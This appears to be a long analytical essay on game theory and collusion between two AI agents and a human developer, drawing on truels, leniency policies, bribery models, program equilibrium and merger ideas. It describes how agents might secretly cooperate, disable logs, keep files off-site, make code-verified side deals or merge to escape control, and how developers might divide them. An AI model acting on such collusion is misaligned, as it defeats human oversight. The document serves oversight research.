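Both results depend heavily on the rule that a majority always wins, but in reality a party with 51 percent of the resources can't count on destroying one with 49. In the model in Robert Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), states lose something by fighting and can't be sure who will win. A state that joins the stronger side is more likely to win, but it will be in a weaker position when dividing the gains with its partner. Powell found that states often wait, or join the stronger side, instead of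 helping to balance against it. So even if B refuses to join A, the defender can't assume that B will help it, because B may prefer to let the other two weaken each other.

A developer also seems unlikely to give one AI agent half of everything the developer controls just to be safe from the other. Treating the agents unequally to break up their alliance could require giving up less. A concession like this makes more sense between states or companies, which already hold large shares of what they are fighting over and can survive giving some of it away.

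### The three-way duel

So far, the defender has been strong enough to make an attack risky. A human defender weaker than both agents might instead hope that they will be too busy fighting each other to attack it. A three-way duel, or truel, offers some support for this hope. Flitney and Abbott describe a standard, non-quantum version in *Quantum two and three person duels*. Three people take turns to shoot until only one is alive. The weakest shoots first and hits one time in three. The middle player shoots second and hits two times in three. The strongest shoots last and never misses.

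The weakest player does best by missing on purpose. The middle player then shoots at the strongest, the more dangerous opponent, and hits with probability 2/3. If that shot hits, the weakest faces the middle player in a duel and shoots first. The weakest wins this duel with probability 3/7, because it has a 1/3 chance of hitting at once and a 2/9 chance that both miss and the duel starts again. If the middle player misses, the strongest kills the middle player, and the weakest gets one shot with a 1/3 chance of hitting.

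The weakest therefore survives with probability 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40 percent. The middle player's chance is 24/63, and the strongest player's is 14/63. If the weakest began by shooting at the strongest, its chance would fall to about 31 percent. Shooting first at the middle player would lower it to about 26 percent, because a hit would leave the strongest with no one else to aim at.

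Other rules can give similar results. *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* examines a version in which chance decides who shoots next and each player aims at the stronger of its two opponents. When the players' accuracies are 80, 60 and 40 percent, their chances of survival are 8/27, 9/27 and 10/27 respectively, so the less accurate a player is, the more likely it is to survive.

But this assumes that the two stronger players can't agree to remove the weakest first. Suppose the weakest has just missed on purpose, and the other two consider shooting it before they fight each other. The weakest would then die that round, because the strongest would hit it if the middle player didn't. But the middle player has a two in three chance of killing the weakest itself, and then the strongest would kill the middle player. The agreement would lower the middle player's chance of survival from 24/63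 to 14/63, so it refuses. Like B in the earlier example, it would be helping to remove the one opponent it could handle.

Now suppose the strongest player can make a binding promise to let the middle player shoot first in the duel that follows. The table compares the results.

| After the weakest misses on purpose | Weakest survives | Middle survives | Strongest survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The stronger two fight each other** | 25/63 | 24/63 | 14/63 |
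| **They shoot the weakest first, with no promise** | 0 | 14/63 | 49/63 |
| **They shoot the weakest first, with a binding promise** | 0 | 42/63 | 21/63 |

With the promise, both stronger players do better than they would by fighting each other at once. But if the promise weren't binding, the strongest would break it once the middle player had killed the weakest, because it could then shoot and be certain to win. If the weakest foresaw a binding pact, it would no longer miss on purpose. It would do best to shoot at the strongest immediately, but its chance of survival would be only 3/63.

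The two stronger players may not need an agreement to spare each other. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* studies a three-way duel in which the weakest player shoots last and everyone gets nothing if all three hold their fire in succession. In one equilibrium, the strongest holds fire as long as the middle player hasn't targeted it. If the middle player also holds fire, the weakest has to shoot at someone to avoid ending the game with no prize, and the strongest has the best chance of survival. The usual equilibrium, in which the two stronger players shoot at each other, still exists, and the rules alone don't determine which one occurs. A weak defender that sees no sign of a deal therefore can't assume that its stronger rivals will fight each other.

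An enforceable agreement could also save all three. *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) studies players who never miss, and who want first to survive and then to have as few others as possible survive. If they all shoot simultaneously in each of several rounds and no one can enforce an agreement, nobody survives. If agreements are enforceable, an agreement to hold fire can be stable. A weak party is therefore in danger when the others can make a binding deal without it, but such a deal could protect it if they include it.

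Flitney and Abbott note that three duelists who never miss and who take turns shooting may also hold their fire if the game has no last round, because whoever kills first becomes the next target. In the three-way duels that Bossert and colleagues study, which have a fixed number of rounds, someone always shoots.

A truel probably exaggerates how much two AI agents would want to fight. Each player in a truel wants to be the only one left, whereas two agents with partly overlapping interests might be content to share what they win. Bossert and colleagues also allow each player to have a main enemy, the opponent it would rather see dead. If players take turns over several rounds and one of them is neither opponent's main enemy, that player is the only survivor. So if the defender is both agents' main enemy, the defender dies, and the survivor is the agent the defender minded less.

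## Can the defender set the two agents against each other?

Two agents that would both gain from a weaker defender still have to divide the gains, and the defender can try to set them against each other over the division. It can treat them unequally, so that one has too much to lose by sharing with the other, or it can reward whichever agent reports the other first.

### Guarding one side less

Gholami, Wilder and colleagues (2016), in *A Game Theoretic Approach on Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries*, studied unequal treatment in a model of wildlife poaching. Rangers protect a park from two poachers, A and B, who hunt in separate halves. The rangers decide how often to guard each spot, and the poachers see this before choosing where to set a trap. A poacher gains the value of the animals at the chosen spot if it is unguarded and incurs a penalty if it is guarded.

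The poachers can work alone or together. If both agree to collude, they still hunt in separate halves but share all gains and losses equally. Each successful attack then also earns a bonus, ε, at the rangers' expense, for instance because the poachers share transport. A bonus can also come from combining different strengths. In *Toward Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Gholami, Wilder and colleagues give the example of American payday lenders that partner with Native American tribes, which are exempt from state lending rules.

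Suppose that ε is 1, that both poachers would be sure of earning the bonus, and that each expects to gain 3 alone. Together they would get 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, or 4 each, so they collude. Now the rangers move some guards from A's half to B's, so that A expects 4.5 alone and B expects 1.5. Colluding would still bring each 4, so B would like to share, but A refuses because it expects more alone.

More generally, let *a* and *b* be what A and B expect to gain alone. The two bonuses add at most 2ε, so an equal share is worth at most (*a* + *b*)/2 + ε. If *a* − *b* is at least 2ε, A expects to gain at least that much alone and has no reason to accept an equal share. A smaller gap often suffices, because failed attacks earn no bonus. If each attack succeeds half the time, the bonuses add only ε on average, and a gap of ε is enough.

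To create the gap, the rangers have to leave A's half more exposed than they would like. If the gap is too small, the poachers collude anyway and A's half is still more exposed, so a weak attempt to divide them can be worse than treating them equally.

### What human players did

The researchers tested this on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. *Divide to Defend*, in the conference volume *Decision and Game Theory for Security* (edited by Zhu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2016), gives a fuller account. Each player played a poacher hunting hippos in one half of a park. The instructions suggested that the other poacher was a person, but it was a computer program that offered to collude when it had the worse half and refused when it had the better one. Each version of the game had 50 players, who earned 50 cents plus a bonus of up to $1.32,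 depending on their results.

The experiment used two layouts of animals, a collusion bonus of 1, and gaps of 0, 1, 2 and 3 between what each poacher could expect to win alone. If players cared only about their own winnings, the favoured poacher should collude if the gap was below 0.9 in the first layout, or 0.8 in the second, and refuse if it was larger.

Among real players, the proportion of favoured players who wanted to collude fell gradually as the gap grew, with no such sharp change. Some refused at small gaps, when sharing would have earned them more, and others still wanted to share at large gaps, when it would have cost them money. Disfavoured players mostly wanted to collude whatever the gap.

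Players whose answers to a questionnaire after the game put the group ahead of the individual were more willing to collude in nearly every condition. Players also underestimated low chances of meeting a guard and overestimated high ones. When the researchers built a guarding plan around these tendencies, the rangers lost less than under any of the four fixed gaps in either layout. The difference was statistically significant in six of the eight comparisons.

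Less collusion didn't always help the rangers. In the second layout, they lost less at a gap of 2 than at a gap of 3, even though more players wanted to collude at 2. Beyond some point, leaving one half more exposed hurts the rangers more than the remaining collusion does.

The stakes were small and the players were human, but the results still give a developer reason to measure how its own agents respond to unequal treatment. The agents may stop sharing before or after sharing stops benefiting them.

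### If the agents can renegotiate the split

The method depends heavily on equal sharing. Gholami and colleagues chose an equal split partly because people tend to dislike unequal outcomes and partly to study the decision to collude separately from bargaining. They note that their method also works with other fixed splits. It doesn't work if the attackers can choose the split themselves.

In the example, A expects 4.5 alone, B expects 1.5, and together they would get 8. If A takes 5.5 and B takes 2.5, each is better off by 1 than alone. A wider gap wouldn't prevent this. Colluding adds the bonus to what the poachers could get separately, no matter how the rangers divide their guards, and some division of that bonus benefits both. To prevent collusion, the defender would have to remove the bonus or stop one attacker from compensating the other.

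A can share its advantage in this game because it keeps the advantage when it colludes. It couldn't if colluding meant losing the advantage. In the original numerical game, a joint violation brings A and B 20 and the single penalty takes away 15, which leaves 5 to share. Suppose the developer also gives A computing time worth 6 and withdraws it if A takes part in a violation. The pair would then lose 15 + 6 = 21 from a joint violation, more than the 20 it brings, so B couldn't offer A enough to join.

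This concession works even though the agents can pay each other, and the developer needs to make it to only one of them. But the developer gives up 6 in every round in which A complies, as with the rewards that Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest contrasted with threats. The developer must also be able to tell that A took part, and to withdraw the computing time from A while punishing B.

### Dividing alliances between states

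States have long tried to split opposing alliances. In a 2011 article, *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, the political scientist Timothy Crawford calls these attempts wedge strategies. He argues that the ones likely to have much effect rely on selective accommodation, in which a state makes concessions to one opponent to keep it from siding with another.

Two of his cases come from the years before the Second World War. In the late 1930s, Britain tried to keep Italy apart from Germany, and in 1938 it agreed to recognise Italy's conquest of Ethiopia. Italy still signed an alliance with Germany in May 1939 and entered the war a year later. Germany did better with the Soviet Union. Their pact of August 1939 promised Stalin a free hand in eastern Poland and much of the Baltic region, and it kept him from joining Britain and France.

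A concession therefore has to be worth more than what the other side can offer. Germany could offer Stalin territory that Britain and France were unwilling to give away. Similarly, computing time will not keep A away from B if B can offer something A values more, such as a way out of the developer's control.

The pact also shows why the favoured party might be suspicious. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, after it had defeated France. An agent has less reason to accept privileges if it expects to lose them as soon as the defender has dealt with the other agent. B, meanwhile, may learn that looking like a dangerous ally is a good way to get a concession of its own.

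### Rewarding the first to report

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, Landeo and Spier (2018) analyse a policy that reduces the penalty for offenders who report a joint offence, with the largest reduction for whoever reports first. Their main example is an American insider-trading case from 2014. An executive who had leaked news of a takeover went to prison and paid twice the profits of the people he had tipped off. An associate of his who helped the prosecution paid half his own profits, and another who cooperated early paid no penalty.

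Suppose the defender can punish both A and B but often lacks evidence. As before, each gains 10 from a joint violation and loses 15 if punished. If neither reports, the defender catches both half the time, so the violation is worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 to each on average. If only one reports, the defender has a 90 percent chance of catching the other. The first to report loses only 6, while the second still loses 15. If both report at once, a coin toss decides who counts as first, so each expects to lose 10.5. The table gives A's payoff first.

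| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 2.5, 2.5 | −3.5, 4 |
| **A reports** | 4, −3.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Each agent does better by reporting, whatever the other does. Both would therefore report immediately, because waiting gains nothing and could let the other report first. Each can foresee that a joint violation would leave it with a payoff of −0.5, so neither takes part.

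The first reporter must lose less than 7.5, or an agent that trusted the other to stay silent would stay silent too. But it must also lose more than 5. If it loses 5 or less and the second loses 15, their average loss is at most 10, and the agents no longer lose anything on balance by committing the violation. Both conditions can hold only if the defender would catch a silent pair more than a third of the time. Without leniency, that figure would be two thirds, so leniency halves the detection rate the defender needs.

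A report must also contain good evidence. An agent won't report if it expects to lose more by doing so than by staying silent, so the average penalty for two reporters can't exceed what a lone silent agent expects to lose. For that average to exceed 10, a report must give the defender a better than two in three chance of catching the other agent. When the first report leaves real doubt, Landeo and Spier would also give the second reporter a smaller penalty reduction, so it still has a reason to come forward.

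The defender could be less generous and make the first reporter lose 8. A lone reporter would then get 2, less than the 2.5 it would get if both stayed silent, so mutual silence becomes an equilibrium. Mutual reporting is also an equilibrium, and it is worse for the agents than under the more generous policy because each now expects to lose 11.5. A stays silent only if it is more than 80 percent sure that B will. The less generous policy therefore punishes the agents more heavily if both report, but they will do so only if they distrust each other.

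Human players seem to distrust each other enough to report. In a companion laboratory experiment from 2018 by the same two economists, players reported promptly under both mild and strong leniency. Both policies led to more detection and higher average fines than no leniency, and mild leniency produced the highest fines. The result may not carry over to two copies of one AI model, which could each be more than 80 percent sure of the other simply because they tend to reason alike.

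Landeo and Spier assume that the offenders can't make a binding agreement about reporting. If A and B could, they would bind themselves to silence, because their combined payoff is 5 if both stay silent, 0.5 if one reports and −1 if both do. The offer of leniency would then have no effect.

### What leniency has done to cartels

Competition authorities have used leniency for decades against cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. In 2016, the European Commission fined truck manufacturers 2.93 billion euros for a long-running cartel. MAN, the company that revealed it, avoided its entire fine of around 1.2 billion euros, as Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) describe in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco got smaller reductions that depended on how early they cooperated and how much they helped.

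It is difficult to tell how many cartels such policies prevent, because nobody can count the undiscovered ones. In a 2009 article covering 20 years of American cases, the economist Nathan Miller found that discoveries of cartels rose soon after the United States made its leniency policy more generous in 1993, then fell below the pre-1993 level. One would expect this pattern if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then deterred new ones. Firms learning to hide better could also explain the fall, but not the earlier rise.

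In laboratory experiments, researchers can count every cartel. Landeo and Spier cite a 2012 experiment by Maria Bigoni and colleagues, in which leniency deterred cartels from forming but made the surviving ones more stable. Prices fell to competitive levels only when the policy also paid whistleblowers.

Leniency can even help offenders trust each other. Landeo and Spier also cite work by Paolo Buccirossi and Giancarlo Spagnolo, who showed in 2006 that a policy offering reduced penalties but no reward can make some illegal deals possible. Suppose B pays A in advance to disable a log. A could take the payment and do nothing, so B would normally be unwilling to pay. With leniency, B can credibly threaten to report A for cheating, because B would face only a very small penalty after reporting. That threat gives A a reason to disable the log.

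This is a serious problem for a defender that relies on the agents being unable to enforce a side deal, because the defender's own reporting policy may let them enforce it. A reward for reporting could instead undermine the deal if A would gain more by taking B's payment and immediately reporting it than by keeping its promise.

### Outbidding a bribe

Economists have also asked how an employer can prevent side deals when one employee is supposed to check another. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole modelled a supervisor who may learn something that a worker would pay to keep hidden. The simplest remedy is to offer the supervisor more for reporting the information than the worker would pay to hide it. Contracts that leave no profitable side deal are called collusion-proof.

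Suppose only A can commit a violation, only B can see it, and the defender learns about it only if B reports it. A again gains 10 from the violation and loses 15 if punished. Once A has committed the violation, it would pay B up to 15 to stay silent, so the defender would have to offer more than 15 to be sure of a report.

A smaller reward is enough to prevent the violation. If the reward for reporting A is 11, B will want at least 11 to stay silent. A foresees that a violation worth 10 would cost it 11 in hush money, so it complies, and the defender pays nothing. If B can use only half of what A hands over, a reward just above 5 is enough. Making it harder for the agents to exchange things of value therefore reduces the reward the defender has to offer.

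This works only if B can still change its mind after the violation. If B could bind itself beforehand to stay silent, it would accept a much smaller payment, such as 5, because it can't collect a reward if A never commits the violation. Each agent would then gain 5.

The reward also gives the agents a reason to stage violations. A could commit one, B could report it, and they could split the proceeds. With a gain of 10 from the violation, a reward of 11 and a penalty of 15, they would be ahead by 10 + 11 − 15 = 6. The penalty must exceed the gain and the reward combined to prevent this. Since the reward must exceed the gain of 10, the penalty must exceed 20, as it had to when agents under a priority rule could pay each other.

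Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort pointed out in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (1997) that the parties to a side deal may hide things from each other, which makes it harder for them to agree. A defender can create such uncertainty on purpose by varying what it secretly offers the monitor, as Juan Ortner and Sylvain Chassang proposed in *Making Corruption Harder* (2018).

Suppose the defender privately offers B a reward of either 6 or 11 for reporting, with equal probability. If A offers B slightly more than 6 for silence, half the time B accepts and A keeps just under 4, and half the time B reports and A ends up with −5. On average, A loses about 0.5. Offering slightly more than 11 would cost A more than the violation is worth. A therefore complies. If the reward were always 8.5, the average of the two, A could buy B's silence and still keep almost 1.5. The defender has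 to make sure that B can't prove to A which reward it was offered.

### Could these methods work on AI agents?

In a mostly conceptual survey, Idowu and colleagues map human measures against collusion onto AI systems, grouping them into sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. They suggest that the first agent to leave a collusive arrangement and hand over the relevant logs should escape punishment, and that agents reporting later should get smaller reductions. They also suggest dedicated whistleblower agents that watch the others and earn rewards only for exposing collusion. They did not test these proposals.

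Others hope to make AI systems check each other. Boston College's *Using Game Theory to Make AI Safe Enough* describes a project in which a person would listen to several AI advisers debate. It acknowledges that the advisers must choose not to collude, and the project's rewards are supposed to persuade them not to. The rewards have no effect on an agent that doubts the developer will deliver them.

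#### False accusations

If the defender rewards B for reporting on the other agent, B also has a reason to make false reports. Suppose B gains 11 if the defender believes its report and loses 15 if the defender finds that B made it up. B then profits on average from a false accusation if the chance of being believed is above about 58 percent. Without a penalty for lying, B would profit on average from a false accusation that had any chance of being believed.

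Idowu and colleagues point out that human whistleblowers can supply emails and other documents for investigators to check, whereas an AI agent may offer only a summary or a claim about probabilities. A developer could pay only for reports that its own records confirm. This would make lying less profitable, but it would also make reports less useful when records are missing, which is often when the developer most needs a witness.

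Leniency can also push innocent agents to confess. Suppose A has done nothing, but expects B to accuse it and thinks the defender would believe B 90 percent of the time. A expects to lose 13.5 if it stays silent, but would lose only 6 if it falsely confessed before B accused it. If innocent agents often face this choice, complying becomes less safe, and the threat of punishment deters real violations less.

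An agent may also be unaware that it has anything to confess. Idowu and colleagues note that agents can learn to act together without having any internal representation of doing so. They recommend reporting rules that don't rely on an agent's awareness or intent. For instance, a developer could require each agent to report every transfer of computing time, whatever the agent thinks it was for.

#### Retaliation and repeated dealings

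An agent that reports another may have to keep working with it. In the leniency table, A gets 4 by reporting a silent partner and 2.5 by staying silent, so expecting to lose more than 1.5 to later retaliation is enough to make mutual silence an equilibrium again. Anonymous reporting protects many human whistleblowers, but it offers little protection here, because if only two agents knew about the violation, the punished agent can work out who reported it.

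The defender could instead compensate an agent for what it loses when the other retaliates. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for pricing algorithms. The first seller to abandon a collusive price is compensated for lost revenue, but only if the others try to punish it by cutting their own prices. In theory, the guarantee leads every seller to abandon the collusive price without waiting for the others, and the compensation is never paid. Similarly, a developer could promise that if one agent reports the other, it will get back any computing time it loses because the other refuses to cooperate with it.

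Future gains can also keep agents silent. Suppose A and B may get further chances for a joint violation, and each will stop taking part once the other has reported. Each expects to gain 2.5 from every violation if both stay silent, whereas an agent that reports gains 4 once and nothing afterwards. Silence can then be an equilibrium if the chance of another opportunity after each violation is at least 37.5 percent.

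Complete immunity would make reporting more tempting. If the first reporter lost nothing, it would get 10, and an agent would stay silent only if the chance of another opportunity were at least 75 percent. But if both reported, each would lose only 7.5 on average, so a joint violation would still be worth 2.5 to each.

Complete immunity also gives the agents a reason to take turns reporting. If A reports one violation while B stays silent, and they swap roles for the next, each agent gains 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 over the two violations. That is 3.25 per violation, compared with 2.5 if both stay silent. Idowu and colleagues warn that AI agents might use leniency in this way. A developer could refuse immunity to an agent that has already had it, but would need to recognise the agent after a reset or under a new name.

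Preventing long relationships between the agents may be more effective. Idowu and colleagues suggest changing agents' partners, hiding their identities from each other and limiting what they can see of each other's actions. Limiting what they see works much like a sealed-bid auction, in which a cartel member can underbid its partners before they can respond. But limits on communication can also prevent useful cooperation, and they may leave B with less to report, since each agent has to see some of what the other does to inform on it.

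#### Agents that value the joint aim more

So far, A and B have each wanted something for themselves. Suppose they also share an aim, such as keeping a copy of some file on an outside server, and each values success at *J*. The aim succeeds only if both stay silent, so each now gets 2.5 + *J* from mutual silence. If *J* is greater than 1.5, this is more than the 4 an agent would get by reporting a silent partner.

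Mutual reporting is still an equilibrium, because an agent that expects the other to report can't save the aim by staying silent. The outcome depends on trust, and the more the agents value the aim, the less trust they need to stay silent. If *J* is 4.5, an agent stays silent when it is more than 50 percent sure that the other will too. If *J* is 10.5, the threshold falls to 25 percent. The defender could offer larger rewards, but these reduce how much the agents lose from a violation that both report.

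Two copies with exactly the same goal care only about their combined payoff. In the leniency table, that payoff is highest when both stay silent, so offering leniency does not divide them. Treating them unequally fails for the same reason, since a favoured copy loses nothing by sharing its advantage with the other. Both would also want the bonus from working together.

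## Could two AI agents make a deal that shuts humans out?

Many of the defences described so far fail if A and B can make binding promises. B can then compensate A for taking the only sanction, both can agree not to report each other, and A can promise B a share of what they win. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others expect sufficiently capable AI systems to make such deals easily. On this view, people facing several AIs would in effect be facing one, much as a wild animal that wanders into a town faces humans who act together despite their quarrels. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), predicts that AIs smart enough to matter will probably collude.

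Two AI agents might make a deal that shuts humans out by reading each other's code, merging into a single successor, or reasoning so similarly that they don't need to talk. They might also negotiate faster than people can. These possibilities rest on very different assumptions, and some fit today's neural networks much better than others.

### Programs that read each other's code

The earlier leniency game is a prisoner's dilemma. If A and B both stay silent about a joint violation, each gets 2.5. If both report it, each gets −0.5. If only one reports, it gets 4 and the other gets −3.5. Each agent does better by reporting whatever the other does, so both report.

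In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before acting. Suppose B submits a program that stays silent if the other program's text is identical to its own, and reports otherwise. The table shows what A can achieve.

| A's program | What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
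| **The same program as B's** | Both stay silent | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **Always report** | Both report | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Always stay silent** | Only B reports | −3.5 | 4 |

A can never get the 4. If A switches to a program that reports B, the program's text is different, so B's program reports A too. The same is true for B. Neither agent can gain by changing only its own program, and Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. The defender's offer of leniency no longer divides the agents, even though they play only once and nobody enforces an agreement between them. However, two programs that always report are also in equilibrium, so being able to read each other's code makes the deal possible but doesn't guarantee it.

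The deal is stable because A can't change its program without also changing what B's program does. This holds only if the program A shows B is the one A will run. If A could swap programs at the last moment, it would show B the copy-checking program and then run one that reports.

Tennenholtz also showed that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, which is −0.5 in this game. The agents could therefore agree on a program for A that reports 40 percent of the time and a program for B that always stays silent, with each program reporting if the other side runs anything else. A would expect 3.1 and B only 0.1, but B would do worse by backing out. Code inspection can enforce a very unequal deal as well as a fair one, so the agents would still have to bargain over which to adopt.

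### When the programs differ

If a partner's code contains a single extra space, the copy-checking program will report that partner, even if it would have stayed silent. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, considers this equilibrium too fragile to expect in practice and proposes a program that simulates its opponent instead. For example, the program could stay silent 5 percent of the time without running the simulation. The rest of the time, it would run the other program to see how that program would treat it, then do the same.

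When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs stays silent, and every program above it in the chain copies that answer. Both agents therefore stay silent, after about 20 runs on average. If one program always reported, its opponent would stay silent only 5 percent of the time. The reporting program's expected payoff would be 0.05 × 4 − 0.95 × 0.5 = −0.275, far less than 2.5.

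Another approach uses mathematical proof. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues designed programs that can cooperate without having identical code and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. Andrew Critch and colleagues later studied versions that search only for proofs up to a certain length. In the leniency game, one of these versions would report unless it found a proof that the other program would stay silent.

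Two copies of this program will both stay silent if they search far enough, even though each first needs a proof about the other. If the statement "both stay silent" had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and stay silent, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So there is a proof that both stay silent for the programs to find.

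Proof-based programs can still fail to agree. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) paired a suspicious program, which reports unless it finds a proof that the other will stay silent, with a trusting one, which stays silent unless it finds a proof that the other will report. They found that the suspicious program always reports and the trusting one always stays silent, however long they search. Two agents that can both reason perfectly about code could therefore end up with payoffs of 4 and −3.5 because they chose different defaults.

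### Tests with language models

Reading an opponent's code used to be too hard to be very useful. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs that could read each other's code. The top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Language models are much better at reading code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. With comments removed and revealing class names replaced, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time. It was still right 84 percent of the time when the researchers scrambled every name in the code.

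They then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair rewrote its programs over ten rounds, and from the second round on, each agent could see its opponent's previous program. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. The researchers also simulated a population in which successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, while in a game of collecting coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximise their score always did.

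The agents clearly reacted to each other, since about 90 percent of their later programs had a visible connection to the opponent's previous one. But the programs themselves examined the opponent's code much less after the first round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs moved towards simple rules such as copying the opponent's last move. Such rules can support cooperation in repeated games even if nobody can see any code, so the experiment doesn't show that reading code made cooperation possible.

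Glass tested strategies written in ordinary English. In each round, one player decides whether to share 60 units equally or take them all, and the decision may depend on the text of the other player's strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and worked out what the decision would be. Glass assumes that extra units matter less the more a player has, so a player gains about five times as much by receiving a share as it loses by giving one.

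Of nine strategies, the winner shared only with players that would share with it, and scored 59.1 in total. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. Two other models agreed with at least 96 percent of Claude's decisions. When the winning strategy played against itself, its rule was equally consistent with both players sharing and both players taking, and Claude chose sharing. Glass attributes this choice to the model acting as judge, since nothing in the strategy determines which outcome to pick.

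Glass's results depend on the mix of strategies, seven of which were conditional. If everyone else always took, no strategy could do better than taking. The test also assumes that players follow the strategies they publish, which is the part of the problem that matters most here. Claude applied each text as written, so no player could publish a friendly strategy and then break it, but an AI agent can describe its plans to another agent and then not follow them.

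### How much the agents need to see

Duclaux and colleagues also studied a set of eight programs that get only a clue about which opponent they face. They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the clue removes. A cautious program cooperates only if it is, say, 80 percent sure that it faces a program it would cooperate with. At that level of caution, there was no fully cooperative equilibrium when transparency was 0.47, but there was one at 0.48, where every simulated population ended up fully cooperating.

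Less cautious programs needed much less information. When 50 percent certainty was enough, the threshold was 0.14 for clues about behaviour and 0.07 for clues about the text of the code. Completely cautious programs needed full transparency. The exact thresholds are specific to these eight programs, but if real agents behave similarly, a developer could greatly reduce the information its agents have about each other and see no effect until the reduction crossed some threshold.

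What each agent sees of the other must also indicate how the other will act. For example, if B can only test A on sample questions, A can behave well on those and differently in the actual interaction. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can make its program act however it likes without changing what the other sees, mutual inspection doesn't change the possible outcomes in which neither player randomises. In the leniency game, both agents would report.

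This is a serious obstacle for today's neural networks. An agent with another's weights could copy and run them, but it couldn't tell from reading billions of numbers whether the other would keep a promise. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their short programs and large neural networks, and expect research into models' internal workings to help close it. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, in the book's supplement, suggests that hypothetical AIs may learn to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy.

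Today's agents can write short programs, so they could use a more modest version in which a program carries out the deal. Suppose B agrees to disable a log in return for computing time from A. A script could hold the computing time and release it once the log stops. Each agent could check the script without understanding the other's mind. But the script would have to run where neither agent could tamper with it, and a defender who found it could read it as easily as the agents could, then delete it.

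### Merging into one successor

Two AIs might merge instead of making a deal that has to be enforced. In *trade or merge?*, a 2008 message to the SL4 mailing list, Wei Dai compares them to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with what each doesn't know about the other. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the owners have to make managers and employees serve the company's interests. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to pursue their combined aims.

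In an earlier example, A held 40 percent of a resource and B held 25, and B stayed out of an alliance because it feared being left alone with A. A merger could solve this problem. Suppose A and B build a successor that will devote 65 percent of everything to A's aims and 35 percent to B's, and hand over all they have to it. Both do better than by leaving the defender in place, and neither remains to betray the other.

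The two agents would still have to trust the successor they build together. Supporters of the idea suggest that they could agree on a design, build the successor where both can watch, and transfer their resources gradually. Neither would then have to rely on the other's proof of honesty, which might be faked. But they would have to be able to predict from the design what the successor would do. They would also be exposed if the defender noticed the construction or the transfers before they were finished.

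Even two honest AIs may not want to merge if they hold different beliefs. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, another message on the list, gives the example of a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 to each AI. Trying a combination costs a dollar that would be worth 2 elsewhere. Each AI is 90 percent sure of a different combination. Alone, each would try its own, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A merged successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination about a 45 percent chance. A try would be worth only 1.35 to it, so it would keep the dollar, and each AI therefore expects more from staying separate.

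No current AI system can merge in this way. Neural networks don't store their aims in a separate part that someone could extract and combine with another network's, and nobody knows how to train a successor with guaranteed aims. Some supporters reply that future AIs whose aims are easy to separate would outcompete the rest because they could cooperate better. That might happen eventually, but it doesn't apply to two agents built from current models.

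### Reasoning alike

Two AIs might cooperate without exchanging code or messages if they think in the same way. If A and B are exact copies in identical situations, they will make the same choice. In the leniency game, they will therefore get 2.5 each if they stay silent and −0.5 each if they don't, so silence is better for both.

The copies don't have to be perfect. Suppose A thinks B will make the same choice as A with probability *c*. Silence is then worth 6*c* − 3.5 to A, and reporting is worth 4 − 4.5*c*. Silence is better if *c* is above about 71 percent.

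Many decision theorists reject this calculation because it treats A's choice as a guide to B's, even though A's choice doesn't affect what B does. On the standard view, A should take B's choice as given, and reporting is then better whatever B does. This holds even if A can predict B well, because if A is confident that B will stay silent, it can be equally confident of getting 4 by reporting. Yudkowsky helped develop an alternative theory in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for everyone who uses the same reasoning. Whether two similar agents would cooperate therefore depends on both how similar they are and how they reason about that similarity.

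The AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis argues that very capable AIs might meet both conditions. For any situation and set of goals, he says, some action is best, and better reasoners get closer to finding it. AIs should therefore reason more alike as they become more capable, and predict each other far better than humans can predict them. An AI that considered betraying the others would realise that they had all reached the same plan, and that they would all do better by dropping it. Humans would be left out because they couldn't follow the reasoning or take part in it.

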